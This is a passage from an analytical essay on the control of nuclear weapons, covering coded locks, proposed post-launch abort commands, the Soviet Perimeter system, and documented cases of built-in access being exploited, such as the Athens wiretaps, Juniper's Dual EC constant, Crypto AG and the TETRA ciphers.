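Blair (2015) replied with extracts from Air Force documents. According to the Minuteman manual in force in June 1973, the eight switches on the enabling panel were normally set to 00000000. To enable the missiles, a crew member turned a separate switch on the panel. The launch checklist had no step for entering a code. Unlock codes first appeared in the March 1978 manual, which required the crew to enter one before turning that switch.

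According to the official history of Strategic Air Command (SAC) for 1977, SAC wanted to save money by employing fewer launch crews. The remaining crews would work more frequent shifts, and SAC decided to let one crew member sleep on duty. It therefore needed a new way to stop the person who was awake from acting alone. Under a programme called Rivet Save, it removed the enabling code from the launch centres and installed panels that needed a code sent from outside with the launch order.

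These documents strongly support Blair's main claim. If SAC had to remove the code from the launch centres in 1977, crews before then had everything they needed to enable the missiles. The evidence that the switches stayed at zero during an actual launch is less direct, because it depends on Blair's memory and on the absence of a checklist step for changing them. The denial might be defensible on a narrow reading of "used to enable", but it did not give Congress the important fact that no outside code had been necessary.

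Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, objected that Blair had confused permissive action links with "use control systems". The Minuteman panel was in the launch centre, whereas the locks that Wiesner described were on the weapons or their arming sockets. The problem that Blair described remains despite this distinction, because a coded panel protects against unauthorised use only if the people it is meant to restrain do not know the code.

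A Soviet spy who learned about the zeros could not have launched a missile from Moscow, because he would still have needed people inside a guarded underground bunker. The setting mattered most if there was an intruder or a disloyal crew. After leaving the Air Force in 1974, Blair urged it to consider the threat of terrorists capturing a launch centre. The people who decided how seriously to take this threat thought they had a protection that did not exist. In a review of Eric Schlosser's history of American nuclear accidents, Blair (2014) argued that secrecy had hidden such dangers from presidents and defence secretaries as well as the public.

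Other weapons also went without coded locks for a long time. In 1974 the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, found that some short-range nuclear weapons still had none, and in 1981 about half of American nuclear weapons had only mechanical locks. The Navy was the last service to accept coded control, in 1996 or 1997.

### Sharing locks with other nuclear states

The United States offered its lock technology to the Soviet Union in 1971. The usual explanation is that American locks could not prevent an unauthorised Soviet launch, which would kill Americans as surely as an authorised one. Sharing the general design also did little to weaken American security if the locks followed Kerckhoffs's principle, because a Soviet engineer who understood an American lock would still lack its code.

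In the early 1970s, American scientists helped France with its locks indirectly because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty restricted what they could hand over. French scientists described their own work, and the Americans told them when they were on the wrong track. A lock deep inside a weapon is hard to explain without describing the weapon, and in the 1990s the Clinton administration turned down a Chinese request for help because it thought the answer would reveal too much about American warheads.

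When American officials considered helping Pakistan, Pakistani officials feared that a lock from the United States might contain a way to disable the weapons remotely. A state has to trust the supplier of a lock at least as much as it distrusts the people the lock restrains, which makes it difficult for one state to supply locks for another's weapons even when both would benefit.

After the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine had a large nuclear arsenal on its territory, but Russia held the lock codes and controlled the command links needed to use it. According to one later history, by early 1994 the locks were the only barrier to full Ukrainian control of the warheads on missiles and bombers. Ukraine agreed that year to give the weapons up, so nobody learned how long the locks would have held. Ukrainian engineers would have had physical possession and several years to work, conditions that Wiesner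 thought his 1962 hardware could not fully withstand.

### Why operational missiles have no abort command

A test missile normally carries explosives that a safety officer on the ground can set off by radio if the missile flies off course. The same system protects people near civilian launches, and an officer used it to destroy the space shuttle *Challenger*'s boosters after the shuttle broke apart. Missiles in service with nuclear warheads have no such device.

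The best-known explanation came from General Thomas Power, an early head of SAC, who argued that a recall or self-destruct mechanism would let agents with the right knowledge "dud" the weapon. *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* (Allen and Levin, 2024) quotes him from Schlosser's book. Schlosser adds that SAC feared the Soviets might find a way to detonate all of its missiles in flight.

The second fear is much worse. A state that lost a few missiles to an enemy's false abort commands could still retaliate with the rest, but an enemy that could destroy all of them might think it could safely attack first. As with the drone fleets, the danger is smaller if each missile has its own code, but SAC does not seem to have drawn this distinction in public.

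The physicist Sherman Frankel found no study of the matter when he searched the archives of the Air Force and several defence contractors and spoke with former officials who should have known of one, including McNamara (Frankel, 1990, *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction*). He may have missed a secret study, but the refusal seems to have rested more on Power's intuition than on any calculation of the risk.

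Frankel also thought the refusal was hard to reconcile with the 1971 Accidents Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union each promised to make every effort to render harmless or destroy a weapon launched by accident or without authorisation. A government that has never installed a means of doing so can say that it had no measures to take. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, described the obligation as "every feasible effort", so Frankel's case depended on showing that an abort command was feasible.

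Without an abort command, missile crews had only crude ways to stop an accident. According to the 1962 Minuteman manual, one alarm meant that about half the conditions for a launch had already been met. Recalibrating the missile would then prevent an accidental launch for about two hours and forty minutes. Blair writes that after that, the Strategic Air Command could only park a truck on top of the silo and hope that it would fall in and crush the missile when the lid opened. Crews parked trucks on silos for this purpose several times during the Cold War. An enemy could not trigger this method by radio, but it was useless once a missile had left the silo.

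### Frankel's design

Frankel proposed a complete control path for destroying a missile after launch. It begins with detection, because an owner must know about a launch to cancel it. Radar or sensors near the silos could report the launch of a land-based missile. Early-warning satellites could detect the engine heat of missiles launched from land or from submarines. Cruise missiles give off too little heat for satellites to detect, so each would carry a small transmitter to report its launch. The transmitter could delay its signal to avoid revealing the position of the ship or aircraft that fired the missile.

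The report would go to a control centre, where someone would have to decide whether the launch was authorised. Frankel reserved this decision for people entitled to order a launch. At lower levels of command, different people would operate the launch and destruct controls, so that one disloyal officer could not both fire a missile and prevent its destruction. If the president delegated the power to launch during a war, he would have to delegate the power to destroy launched missiles to the same level.

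The destruct command would normally travel through satellites, because the missile would soon be beyond the horizon. Two or three satellites in geosynchronous orbit, where a satellite keeps pace with the Earth's rotation, would cover most flight paths. Frankel estimated the transmitter power with a standard formula:

received power = transmitted power × antenna gain × receiving area ÷ (4π × distance²)

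Frankel chose a beam wide enough to cover the whole visible Earth, which gives an antenna gain of 158, and a distance of 42,000 kilometres. The antenna on the warhead had to receive from every direction, so its effective area was only about 8 square centimetres. He allowed for 50 different codes of 32 bits, each sent six times within ten minutes, with the transmitter silent for nine tenths of that time. This comes to 9,600 bits in one minute of transmission, or 160 bits a second. At that rate, random noise in an ordinary receiver has a power of about 6.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ watts. Frankel wanted a signal 100 times stronger than the noise and calculated that this would take at most 12 watts, roughly the power of a small light bulb.

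The estimate allows for natural noise but not for enemy jamming. Jamming is a smaller problem here than it was for the drones because the target country would want the abort command to get through. Only someone who wanted the missile to arrive would jam the command, such as the rogue officer who launched it or a third state that hoped to start a war.

Frankel then had to choose how the missile would destroy itself. Disarming the warhead would be cheapest and simplest, but the country under attack would still see a missile approaching and might retaliate, so he wanted an explosion that the country's radar or satellites could confirm. Explosives could destroy the missile while its engines were burning, as in tests, but this phase might end before anyone decided to abort. Later in the flight, conventional explosives might leave the other side suspecting a trick, so Frankel preferred to detonate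 the warhead itself in space, at very low yield. X-ray detectors on satellites could then confirm that it was gone. A cruise missile could instead turn towards an empty stretch of ocean, climb to where radar could see it, and broadcast the change.

### Guessing and stealing the code

In Frankel's design, the destruct command is a random number that matches one stored in the missile. An enemy who intercepted it would learn nothing about the number in the next missile, whereas an encrypted message with the words "destroy the weapon" might help him attack the cipher.

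A 32-bit number has 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible values. A computer could transmit all of them quickly, so the receiver would accept only a few attempts and would listen only for a short part of the flight. If it allowed 100 tries, an enemy's chance of guessing correctly would be:

100 ÷ 4,294,967,296 ≈ 1 in 43 million

An enemy who tried this on 1,000 missiles with different codes would have about a 1 in 43,000 chance of destroying even one. A designer today would probably use 128-bit codes. Under Frankel's other assumptions, this would quadruple the bit rate and raise the power to about 48 watts, which is still easy to supply.

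The limit on tries would let someone block the real command by sending wrong codes until the receiver stopped listening, a drawback Frankel does not discuss. He does suggest keeping the time, frequency and format of the transmission secret and changing them periodically, which would make such interference harder. As with jamming, the target country would have no reason to attempt it.

Because an enemy is much more likely to steal a code than to guess it, Frankel would change the codes periodically. The missile would generate a random number as the new code, combine it with a secret random key that both ends already held, and send the result to the control centre over an ordinary line. In his six-bit example, the code is 011010 and the key is 110110. The equipment compares them position by position and writes 1 where they agree and 0 where they differ, which gives 010011. A listener learns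 nothing about the code from this result if the key is random and used only once. The control centre compares the result with its own copy of the key in the same way and recovers 011010.

A spy at one missile field could betray only a small part of the force, but one higher in the chain of command could betray more because more codes would be in one place. Frankel proposed storing groups of codes at separate protected sites. He also suggested splitting each code into pieces kept at different sites, so that no site held the whole code but any large enough set of pieces could be used to rebuild it. If any three of five pieces were enough, for example, a spy would have to steal from three sites, and the owner could still send the command after losing two pieces.

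Launch codes are harder to scatter in this way because the president must be able to use them while an enemy is destroying communications. Frankel expected most aborts to follow an accident in peacetime, when communication links would be intact and officials could spend a few minutes collecting the pieces. Officials can therefore accept some delay for the sake of security when sending an abort command, but not when ordering a launch. The whole abort process must still be completed during the missile's flight, which lasts no more than half an hour.

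### Different settings for peace and war

No storage scheme eliminates the risk of espionage. Frankel reports that McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, said a president would want to hear that there was no risk at all. Frankel responded with a separate disable code that switches off the destruct mechanism.

The destruct mechanism would be active in peacetime and during a crisis. Once the president had irrevocably decided on a nuclear attack, the control centre could send the disable code, either before the launch order went out or after a missile had left. The missile would then ignore any destruct command, including a genuine one, and nobody could turn the mechanism back on remotely. A president who launched on warning, before any enemy warhead had landed, would leave the mechanism active in case the warning was false.

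This is a good answer to Power, since an enemy who had stolen every destruct code could not use them in the war he had saved them for. Frankel concluded that no scientific, cryptographic or logical basis remained for rejecting abort commands on grounds of national security. But his own design gives reasons to doubt such a strong conclusion. The disable code has to reach the missiles, and an enemy who blocked it could still use stolen destruct codes. Sending the code early avoids that danger but gives up the chance to stop a launch the president ordered by mistake. A disloyal officer who had the disable code could launch a missile and make sure nobody could recall it.

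Frankel also gives no estimate of how often a fault in the abort mechanism might destroy a missile. Retired submarine commanders told him they disliked abort commands mainly because of the added complexity and unreliability. They also disliked locks, and when Frankel made them choose, they showed some preference for the abort command, because a lock can stop a captain from firing, whereas an abort command takes effect only after he has done his duty.

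The effect on a president's judgement is harder to predict. Frankel estimated that an abort command would give leaders about 20 more minutes to find out whether a warning was real. He thought this would make a threat to launch on warning more believable, and so a better deterrent. An abort command could also tempt a president to launch early and wait for better information. The other side would see real missiles coming and might not wait for him to cancel. Frankel considered this sort of nuclear "chicken" unrealistic.

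Senior Americans have worried about quick launches. The National Security Archive (2019) describes how William Odom, a White House military aide in the Carter years, advised cancelling the option of launching under attack, partly because the explosions from such a strike could destroy American missiles that followed it. The government disregarded his advice. George W. Bush, as a presidential candidate, later warned that keeping so many weapons on high alert might create unacceptable risks of accidental or unauthorised launch. An abort command would reduce the harm from a false alarm under this posture, but a slower posture would also reduce it, without adding a mechanism to the missile that an enemy could take over.

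### The proposal of 2024

John Allen, a retired Marine Corps general, and Peter Levin, the head of a technology company, revived the idea in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum in September 2024. They argue that officials have badly underestimated how well modern engineering can protect a missile. Cryptography and radio design have improved greatly since Power's time. Programmers could also load new codes into a missile just before launch, leaving a spy little time to steal them.

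Allen and Levin propose a one-way link that can carry an abort command to the missile but nothing back. They say ground stations, ships or satellites could send the command to a land-based missile during the first five minutes, while its engines burn, and for another 20 to 25 minutes as it coasts through space. When the warhead re-enters the atmosphere, hot ionised gas surrounds it and blocks radio waves, and only a few seconds remain after the gas clears. Satellite navigation signals carry about 50 bits a second, which Allen and Levin consider fast enough. At that rate a 128-bit code takes about two and a half seconds, so a commander who waited until the last moment might get one attempt.

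Depending on the stage of flight, the command would destroy the rocket, send it into outer space or disarm the warhead. Disarming the warhead would protect the people below, but it raises Frankel's problem again, because an enemy tracking the warhead on radar could not tell that it was harmless.

The main example used to argue for abort commands is the Soviet false alarm of 1983, when a warning system mistook sunlight on clouds for American missiles and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report false. If he had passed it on and his superiors had retaliated, an abort command might have saved millions of lives. But the missiles would have been Soviet, so an American abort command would have made no difference. Each country would gain most from a mechanism in the other's missiles, which is why Frankel wanted the two governments to study the idea in parallel and share satellites.

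Allen and Levin accept that their scheme works only if nobody has tampered with the electronics inside the missile. They point to the secure chip factory at Sandia National Laboratories and to recent advances in securing the chip supply. These measures would help, but the condition is still hard to meet. Separate codes would not protect against a flaw in a receiver that every missile shared. An isolated missile avoids this risk because it has no abort receiver.

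Advocates of an abort command wanted the Pentagon to include one in Sentinel, the programme to replace Minuteman. In September 2024, they said that US missiles could not be recalled or disarmed after launch, and that officials had deliberately chosen this policy out of concern about electronic sabotage. The policy may have changed by October 2026, and a decision about Sentinel's design could be secret. But fitting receivers to about 400 missiles in silos, and to those on submarines, would be a large project, so operational American missiles very probably still have no abort command.

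### Perimeter and the fear of losing the leadership

Soviet planners faced the risk that an enemy could prevent a launch without entering their command system. A launch order required living leaders and working links to the missile forces. Missiles from the United States took about 30 minutes to arrive, but accurate missiles from a submarine near the coast might take only a few minutes. If American planners knew how long Soviet leaders needed to decide, they could try to kill them before they ordered a launch. If the attack succeeded, the Soviet locks and authentication would keep the surviving missiles in their silos.

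The Soviet Union built Perimeter, which Western writers often call Dead Hand, to give the launch order another route if the normal one fails. A rocket carrying a radio transmitter instead of a warhead flies over the country and broadcasts the order to the missiles below. The United States built the Emergency Rocket Communications System for a similar purpose.

The command rocket is the best-documented part of Perimeter. Soviet engineers began flight-testing it in 1979, and the system entered service in January 1985. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakayev, confirmed in a newspaper interview that Perimeter was still operating.

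In 1992 and 1993, four former Soviet officials gave conflicting accounts of whether a person or the system itself decides to launch the rocket. General Varfolomei Korobushin said that the system could launch all the missiles automatically after sensors detected light, radiation and pressure from nuclear explosions. General Andrian Danilevich said that the leadership had considered an automatic trigger and rejected it as too dangerous. Vitaly Katayev, an adviser to the Communist Party's Central Committee, described a working system that someone had to switch on in a crisis. Viktor Surikov, who worked at a missile research institute, said that engineers had designed an automatic version but that a senior marshal had rejected it on the advice of the same General Korobushin.

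Most of the more recent accounts include a human decision. Valery Yarynich, who helped develop Perimeter, said that a high official first had to switch it on. The system then checked for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil and tested whether the links to the General Staff still worked. If the links worked and no further sign of attack appeared for some time, it shut down. If the links had failed, it passed launch authority to the duty officers in a protected bunker. The journalist David Hoffman also describes three officers who would have to decide whether to launch. In 1993 Blair described a system that could fire automatically, but by 2007 he called it semi-automatic.

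The human version seems more likely, because Yarynich worked on the system and his account explains why others remembered both sensors and people. It would still greatly weaken the "never" side of the requirement, because a few junior officers, cut off from their superiors, would hold a power that normally belongs to the head of state. If the system were already switched on, an accidental explosion combined with a communications failure might put them in that position.

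Yarynich thought Perimeter made a mistaken war less likely. A leader who received an uncertain warning could switch it on and wait, confident that the country would retaliate even if he died. This is an advantage over launching on warning, and it does not require an abort command. But secrecy limited Perimeter's value as a deterrent, because American planners could not take it into account until they knew it existed. The first detailed public accounts came after the Cold War.

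A rival can also change its weapons to get around a backup system designed for one kind of attack, and the owner may then need to replace that system. In 2018 Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of Russia's missile forces, said that the Perimeter backup system might become ineffective after the United States left the treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles. Such missiles could presumably reach Russian command posts quickly from bases in Europe.

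### What peacetime experience can measure

No country has ever ordered a nuclear missile attack in war, so all the evidence on how these mechanisms perform comes from tests, exercises and accidents. The US military regularly tests its launch communications, including through simulated electronic launches of Minuteman missiles twice a year. Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* explains that the military estimates the chance that crews will receive a valid order and carry out every step, but does not combine this figure with the estimated reliability of the weapons. The overall chance that a launch order would succeed is therefore unknown. Multiplying the two figures would give a rough estimate, but it would not fully reflect wartime conditions because an exercise cannot include an enemy who is destroying headquarters and transmitting false messages.

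Performance on the "never" side is just as hard to measure. Blair cites an Air Force list of nearly 1,500 reportable incidents with nuclear weapons between 2009 and 2013. They range from mechanical faults in handling equipment to deliberate violations of safety rules, so the total is a poor measure of the chance of an unauthorised launch. The absence of any such launch does not show that locks work either, because if Blair is right about the zeros, Minuteman crews went about 15 years without an effective coded lock and none launched a missile without orders.

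## Built-in access taken over in communications equipment and drones

There is no public record of an enemy taking over a lock or an abort command in a nuclear system, but there are such takeovers in communications equipment. Companies and governments have built access into telephone exchanges, encryption products and radios, and other parties have later used it. Some of this equipment carried military traffic. Most of the intruders wanted to listen rather than give orders, so these cases are better evidence of how a rival gets into a control path than of what it would do to a weapon once inside.

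### The Athens wiretaps

In Greece, a police officer who wants to tap a phone takes a court warrant to the phone company, whose staff set up the tap in the telephone exchange. Prevelakis and Spinellis, in *The Athens Affair* (2007), explain how this worked in the exchanges that Ericsson supplied to Vodafone Greece. One program inside the exchange copied the call and sent the copy to the police. Staff entered the warrant in a second, optional program. An auditor could compare the taps in the first program with the warrants in the second, and a tap without a warrant would suggest an intruder.

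In early 2003 Vodafone's technicians installed an upgrade that included the tapping program, which allowed the company's exchanges to copy calls. Vodafone had not bought the program for managing warrants, so it had no list of warrants to compare the taps with.

Between August 4 and 10, 2004, just before the Athens Olympics, intruders installed their own software in three Ericsson telephone exchanges. Ericsson had designed the exchanges so that technicians could change the code without a restart that would cut off calls. The intruders used this feature to alter 29 of about 1,760 blocks of code. Their software started taps directly and kept the list of tapped numbers in a separate area of memory. It also changed the command that lists active programs so that technicians would not see the tapping program. The exchanges sent copies of the calls to 14 mobile phones, where the intruders could listen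 to or record them.

They tapped about 100 phones, including those of the prime minister, the ministers of defence and foreign affairs, senior defence ministry staff and members of the navy's general staff. On January 24, 2005, somebody set up two test numbers for tapping at a fourth exchange. That day the exchange began to log errors, and text messages from another company's customers failed to arrive. Vodafone asked Ericsson to find the fault, and on March 4, seven months after the first installation, Ericsson reported the unauthorised software. If the messages had gone through, the tapping might have continued for much longer.

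Vodafone's chief executive had the software removed four days later, which probably warned the intruders. The company later destroyed the visitor books at one exchange and wiped some access logs during an upgrade. Prevelakis and Spinellis could not tell who was responsible, or whether an employee had helped. The Register (2007) reported that police had made no arrests and that speculation centred on foreign intelligence agencies, particularly the US National Security Agency (NSA). That speculation was based on guesses about motive and skill, so the attribution was very weak at that stage.

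Spinellis later reported computer scientist Matt Blaze's view that wiretap functions attract intruders, and agreed with other specialists that proper logs are very important. Vodafone was in an unusually bad position because it had the access mechanism without the record-keeping meant to accompany it. A military could make the same mistake if it accepted a drone software upgrade containing a remote disable function that it had not ordered and did not monitor.

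### Salt Typhoon and American wiretap systems

Since 1994, a US law called CALEA has required phone companies to make their networks capable of court-ordered wiretaps. In October 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported that a Chinese hacking group called Salt Typhoon had broken into several American broadband providers. According to security writer Bruce Schneier's summary, *China Possibly Hacking US “Lawful Access” Backdoor* (2024), the group "might have accessed" the systems used for such wiretaps.

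Later accounts disagree about how important those systems were. EPIC (2025), an American privacy campaign group, claims that the hackers succeeded by exploiting the wiretap system, which would mean that the legal requirement gave them their way in. A senior FBI official described the system as only one of several targets in a campaign with "much broader" aims, according to Nextgov's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024). In that case, the hackers might have broken in without that requirement and then found the wiretap systems among other valuable things. The FBI's version deserves more weight because its investigators could examine the networks, although the bureau relies on wiretaps and has an interest in defending the law that provides them.

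A wiretap system is valuable to a foreign intelligence service even as a secondary target. The service could learn from a list of tapped numbers which of its agents the FBI had identified, and then warn them or use their phones to pass on false information.

The FBI later found that the Salt Typhoon campaign had lasted several years, affected more than 80 countries, and reached military infrastructure as well as wiretap systems, according to Defense-Aerospace's *FBI Reveals Salt Typhoon’s Multi-Year Campaign That Breached Telecom Carriers*. The FBI's investigation began in late spring or early summer 2024, but it is unclear when the hackers first reached the wiretap systems. In February 2026 Michael Machtinger, a senior FBI cyber official, said the threat from the group was "still very much ongoing", according to CyberScoop's *FBI* (2026). American officials openly attribute the campaign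 to China, which makes the attribution much firmer than in Athens, but outsiders cannot check most of the evidence.

### Juniper and the replaced constant

The intruders in Athens had to write a lot of software, but an intruder at Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, got access to encrypted traffic by changing little more than one number.

Juniper's NetScreen devices connected offices through virtual private networks (VPNs), which are encrypted links across the public internet. They made their secret keys from random numbers, so anyone who could predict the numbers could work out the keys. From 2008, their operating system, ScreenOS, used a random-number generator called Dual EC, which the NSA had designed.

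Dual EC uses two published constants, P and Q, which are points on an elliptic curve. A computer can easily multiply a point by a whole number, but nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from the result to the number. The generator holds a secret number s. In each round it produces an output and replaces s with a new secret number:

output = x(s × Q)

new secret number = x(s × P)

Here x means the horizontal coordinate of the point. Normally an eavesdropper who sees the output learns nothing about the new secret number. But suppose that the person who chose Q also knows a number d for which P = d × Q. He can multiply the output point by d:

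d × (s × Q) = s × (d × Q) = s × P

This gives him the new secret number and therefore every later output. Ordinary numbers follow the same pattern. If Q is 5 and d is 3, then P is 15. If s is 7, the output is 35, and 3 × 35 is 105, which is also 7 × 15. Anyone could recover s here by dividing 35 by 5, but that division is impractical on an elliptic curve, so only someone who knows d can work out the new secret number from the output.

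In practice the generator leaves out two of the 32 bytes that describe each output point. An eavesdropper has to try all 65,536 possible values of the missing bytes, which takes a computer very little time, and can use the start of the next output to check which one is right.

Two Microsoft cryptographers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, warned of this danger in 2007. Juniper added Dual EC to ScreenOS the next year with its own Q. In 2013 it told customers that they were safe, partly because ScreenOS passed the output through a second generator that would disguise it. Checkoway, Cohney and colleagues (2016), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident*, reverse-engineered the software and found that the second generator never ran. A loop was supposed to run it until a counter reached 32, but an earlier step had already set the counter to 32.

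Other changes in the same 2008 release made eavesdropping easier. At the start of each connection, a ScreenOS device sends a random value unencrypted. Juniper lengthened this value from 20 to 32 bytes, and an attacker needs about 26 to recover the secret number. The new version also usually generated this value before the secret key for the same connection, so an attacker could predict the key after watching only that connection. Checkoway and colleagues could not establish whether these changes were deliberate, how Juniper had chosen its Q, or whether anyone knew the matching d.

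In 2012 an intruder in Juniper's source code replaced Q with a different point and changed the built-in self-test to match. Juniper shipped the new constant to customers from August of that year. The change let whoever knew d for the new Q read the traffic, and shut out anyone who knew d only for the old one. *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, a later version of the same study, compares this to replacing the key in a system built for police access. In 2013 Juniper reassured customers about its own choice of Q, though it had been shipping the intruder's Q for about a year. Someone separately added a fixed password that gave full control of a device. Juniper found both changes in a code review and announced them on December 17, 2015.

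Checkoway and colleagues tested the attack by buying a Juniper device and installing a Q for which they knew d. They recorded connections in three configurations and decrypted all of them. One configuration also required a shared password, which they already knew. A strong password would have kept out an eavesdropper who didn't know it.

The altered generator's output looked as random as before, so no test of the output could have exposed it. Outside researchers found the change quickly once they compared different versions of the code. Juniper could have found it earlier if it had regularly checked the constants in its products against an independent record.

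The evidence on who breached Juniper comes mostly from unnamed people. According to a 2020 Reuters report carried by TechCentral, Juniper told members of Congress that it blamed a national government, and two people familiar with the case said investigators had concluded that the government was China's. Bloomberg's *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers* (2021) names a Chinese-linked group, APT 5, citing an internal document and two people involved in the investigation. China denies hacking of any kind. Two news organisations reached the same conclusion, which makes it fairly credible, but neither published technical evidence that others could check.

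Juniper told a researcher in 2016 that it had added Dual EC to meet a "customer requirement". Former employees told Bloomberg that the Pentagon had tied some future contracts to Dual EC. According to The Star's *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers* (2021), the customers exposed to spying may have included US military agencies. If these accounts are right, one part of the American government insisted on a component that a rival then used to read the traffic of others. Former intelligence officials told Reuters that the NSA must now weigh the possible damage before seeking built-in access, and arrange for a warning if an adversary discovers and manipulates it.

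A command system could fail in the same way. Suppose that each drone stores a public number to check whether an abort command is genuine, and that headquarters keeps the matching secret key in a vault. An intruder who can alter the drone's software doesn't need to open the vault, because he can store a number that matches his own key. If he replaces the original number, headquarters will notice the next time it tests the command, but if he adds his number beside the original, the test will succeed because both keys will work.

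### Crypto AG and access that lasted

Intelligence agencies call access that only they can use "NOBUS", short for "nobody but us". The longest known attempt at such access involved Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to governments and armed forces. According to Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*, the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and West Germany's foreign intelligence service (BND) each secretly owned half of the company from June 1970. The CIA became the sole owner in June 1994.

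The owners controlled the design of the machines and weakened the ciphers so that their own codebreakers could read the messages. University of Warwick's *Operation Rubicon* puts the number of customer countries at more than 60, while DW's *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?* puts it at more than 120. The figures may cover different periods, but even the lower one includes a large part of the world's governments.

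Argentina used Crypto AG's encryption machines during its 1982 war with Britain over the Falkland Islands. The Washington Post's *How the CIA used Crypto AG encryption devices to spy on countries* (2020) drew on a classified CIA history and reported that the United States passed intelligence about Argentina's military to Britain during the war. Argentina suspected the machines, and the company sent an adviser named Widman to Buenos Aires. According to the Buenos Aires Times' *CIA was able to read Argentina's encrypted messages during Malvinas War*, he blamed an outdated speech-scrambling device and insisted that Argentina's main cipher machine was still "unbreakable". Argentina's suspicion was correct, but it had taken the question to a company that the CIA partly owned. A military that relies on its supplier to investigate a suspected backdoor could be misled in the same way.

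The Crypto AG case is strong evidence against the claim that rivals always end up taking over built-in access. An American newspaper described the suspected rigging in 1995, but the full story came out only in February 2020, nearly 50 years after the secret purchase. The attribution is also much stronger than in the other cases because it comes from the CIA's own history.

But the access was not exclusive. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry found that Switzerland's intelligence service knew about the operation and benefited from it, according to Wikipedia's *Crypto AG*. The Soviet Union and China never bought the machines, but several NATO members did. If Soviet codebreakers had found the weakness, they could have read those members' messages and would have had good reason to keep the discovery secret.

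The CIA and the BND owned the company, which probably helped the secret last. They could influence how engineers designed the machines and how salesmen answered complaints. Nobody outside could remove the weakness or repurpose it by changing one constant, as the intruder did at Juniper. A state that designs and maintains its own abort command has similar control. It has less if a commercial supplier writes the software, because attackers can then also target the supplier's network.

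### The weakened ciphers in TETRA radios

TETRA is a radio standard for police, emergency services and industry. Critical Comms' *Midnight Blue discovers more TETRA vulnerabilities* (2025) reports that organisations in over 100 countries use it, including for military communications. The European standards body ETSI issued it in the 1990s and kept its ciphers secret, contrary to Kerckhoffs's principle. Export rules determine who may have which cipher. In *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*, an ETSI representative told the journalist Kim Zetter that only European public safety authorities may use the TEA2 cipher and that TEA3 serves the same purpose elsewhere. Operators of pipelines, railways and electricity grids often have to use TEA1.

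The TETRA radio cipher TEA1 takes an 80-bit key. In July 2023 the Dutch security consultancy Midnight Blue announced that the cipher contained a step that reduced this key to a much shorter one. *Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms Episode 1* gives the shorter length as 32 bits. Midnight Blue had to extract the secret cipher from radio equipment to discover the step. Crypto Museum reports that an ordinary laptop can find a 32-bit key in a minute. At the same speed, trying every 80-bit key would take more than 500 million years.

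Frankel's 32-bit destruct code was safer because his missile would accept only a few guesses. An eavesdropper, by contrast, can record a radio message and try every key on his own computer without the radio's owner noticing.

ETSI denied that this was a backdoor. It argued that export rules determined the strength of the cipher and that 32 bits were adequate in the late 1990s. Midnight Blue answered by breaking the cipher on a laptop from 1998. *Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms Episode 1* adds that a plain 32-bit key would have satisfied the export rules without hiding anything, although it describes the word "backdoor" as debatable. The hidden reduction is a better reason for using the word than the short key itself, because a buyer who thinks the key has 80 bits cannot judge whether to trust one with 32.

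Some governments seem to have known about the weakness long before the public did. Hackaday's *Did TETRA Have a Backdoor Hidden in Encrypted Police and Military Radios* (2023) cites a leaked 2006 American diplomatic cable about exporting Italian TETRA radios to Iran. The cable described the radios' encryption as "less than 40-bits". If it was referring to TEA1, American officials knew roughly how weak the cipher was 17 years before Midnight Blue told its users.

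Organisations that need more protection can add end-to-end encryption, a second layer that keeps a message secret from one radio to the other. In August 2025 Midnight Blue reported a weakness in this layer too. It had extracted one version from a Sepura radio and found that the cipher reduced a 128-bit key to 56 bits. In *Encryption Backdoor in Military/Police Radios*, Schneier (2025) noted that it was unclear who used this version or whether they knew about the weakness. If each guess took as long as it does for TEA1, one laptop would need about 32 years to try every 56-bit key. An intelligence service could easily use a thousand laptops, which would need about 12 days.

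A TETRA network that supports several ciphers uses the same network key for all of them. According to The Hacker News' *Radio Encryption Flaws* (2025), an attacker who recovers the key through TEA1 can read messages encrypted with TEA2 or TEA3 and insert false ones. TETRA also does not authenticate individual messages, so a receiver cannot tell a false one from a real one. TEA1's reduced strength may have been meant to allow eavesdropping, but it can also let an attacker send false orders, even to users who chose a stronger cipher. Midnight Blue considers networks that carry data particularly exposed. These include networks that machines use to send each other instructions.

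ETSI released the replacement ciphers TEA5, TEA6 and TEA7 in October 2022, before the public announcement, according to Critical Comms' *Five TETRA vulnerabilities found, as full findings released*. But *Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms Episode 1* draws a parallel between TEA7 and TEA1's weakness. A rival who recorded old messages can also still decrypt them after the cipher is replaced.

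### DJI's tracking broadcast

DJI, the leading manufacturer of consumer drones, builds a tracking signal called DroneID into its products. The drone broadcasts its position and its pilot's, so that the authorities can find someone who flies near an airport or a prison. In *Drone Security and the Mysterious Case of DJI's DroneID*, Schiller, Chlosta and colleagues (2023) studied DJI's software and radio signals and worked out how to decode the broadcast.

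DJI originally said the signal was encrypted, according to DroneXL's *DJI drone operators location intercepted* (2023). Schiller and colleagues showed it was not. In Ruhr University Bochum's *Security vulnerabilities detected in drones made by DJI*, Schiller said practically anyone could read the positions of both pilot and drone with fairly simple methods. The group also published a prototype decoder.

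In a war this broadcast could be deadly, because an enemy who knows where the pilot is can shell him instead of trying to shoot down the drone. Both sides in Ukraine have flown DJI drones, so their pilots faced this danger whenever the signal was on. The experiments show that an army could find pilots this way, but not how many pilots were found. An army can also locate a pilot from the radio signals that control his drone, so it is hard to tell whether the broadcast led to any particular attack.

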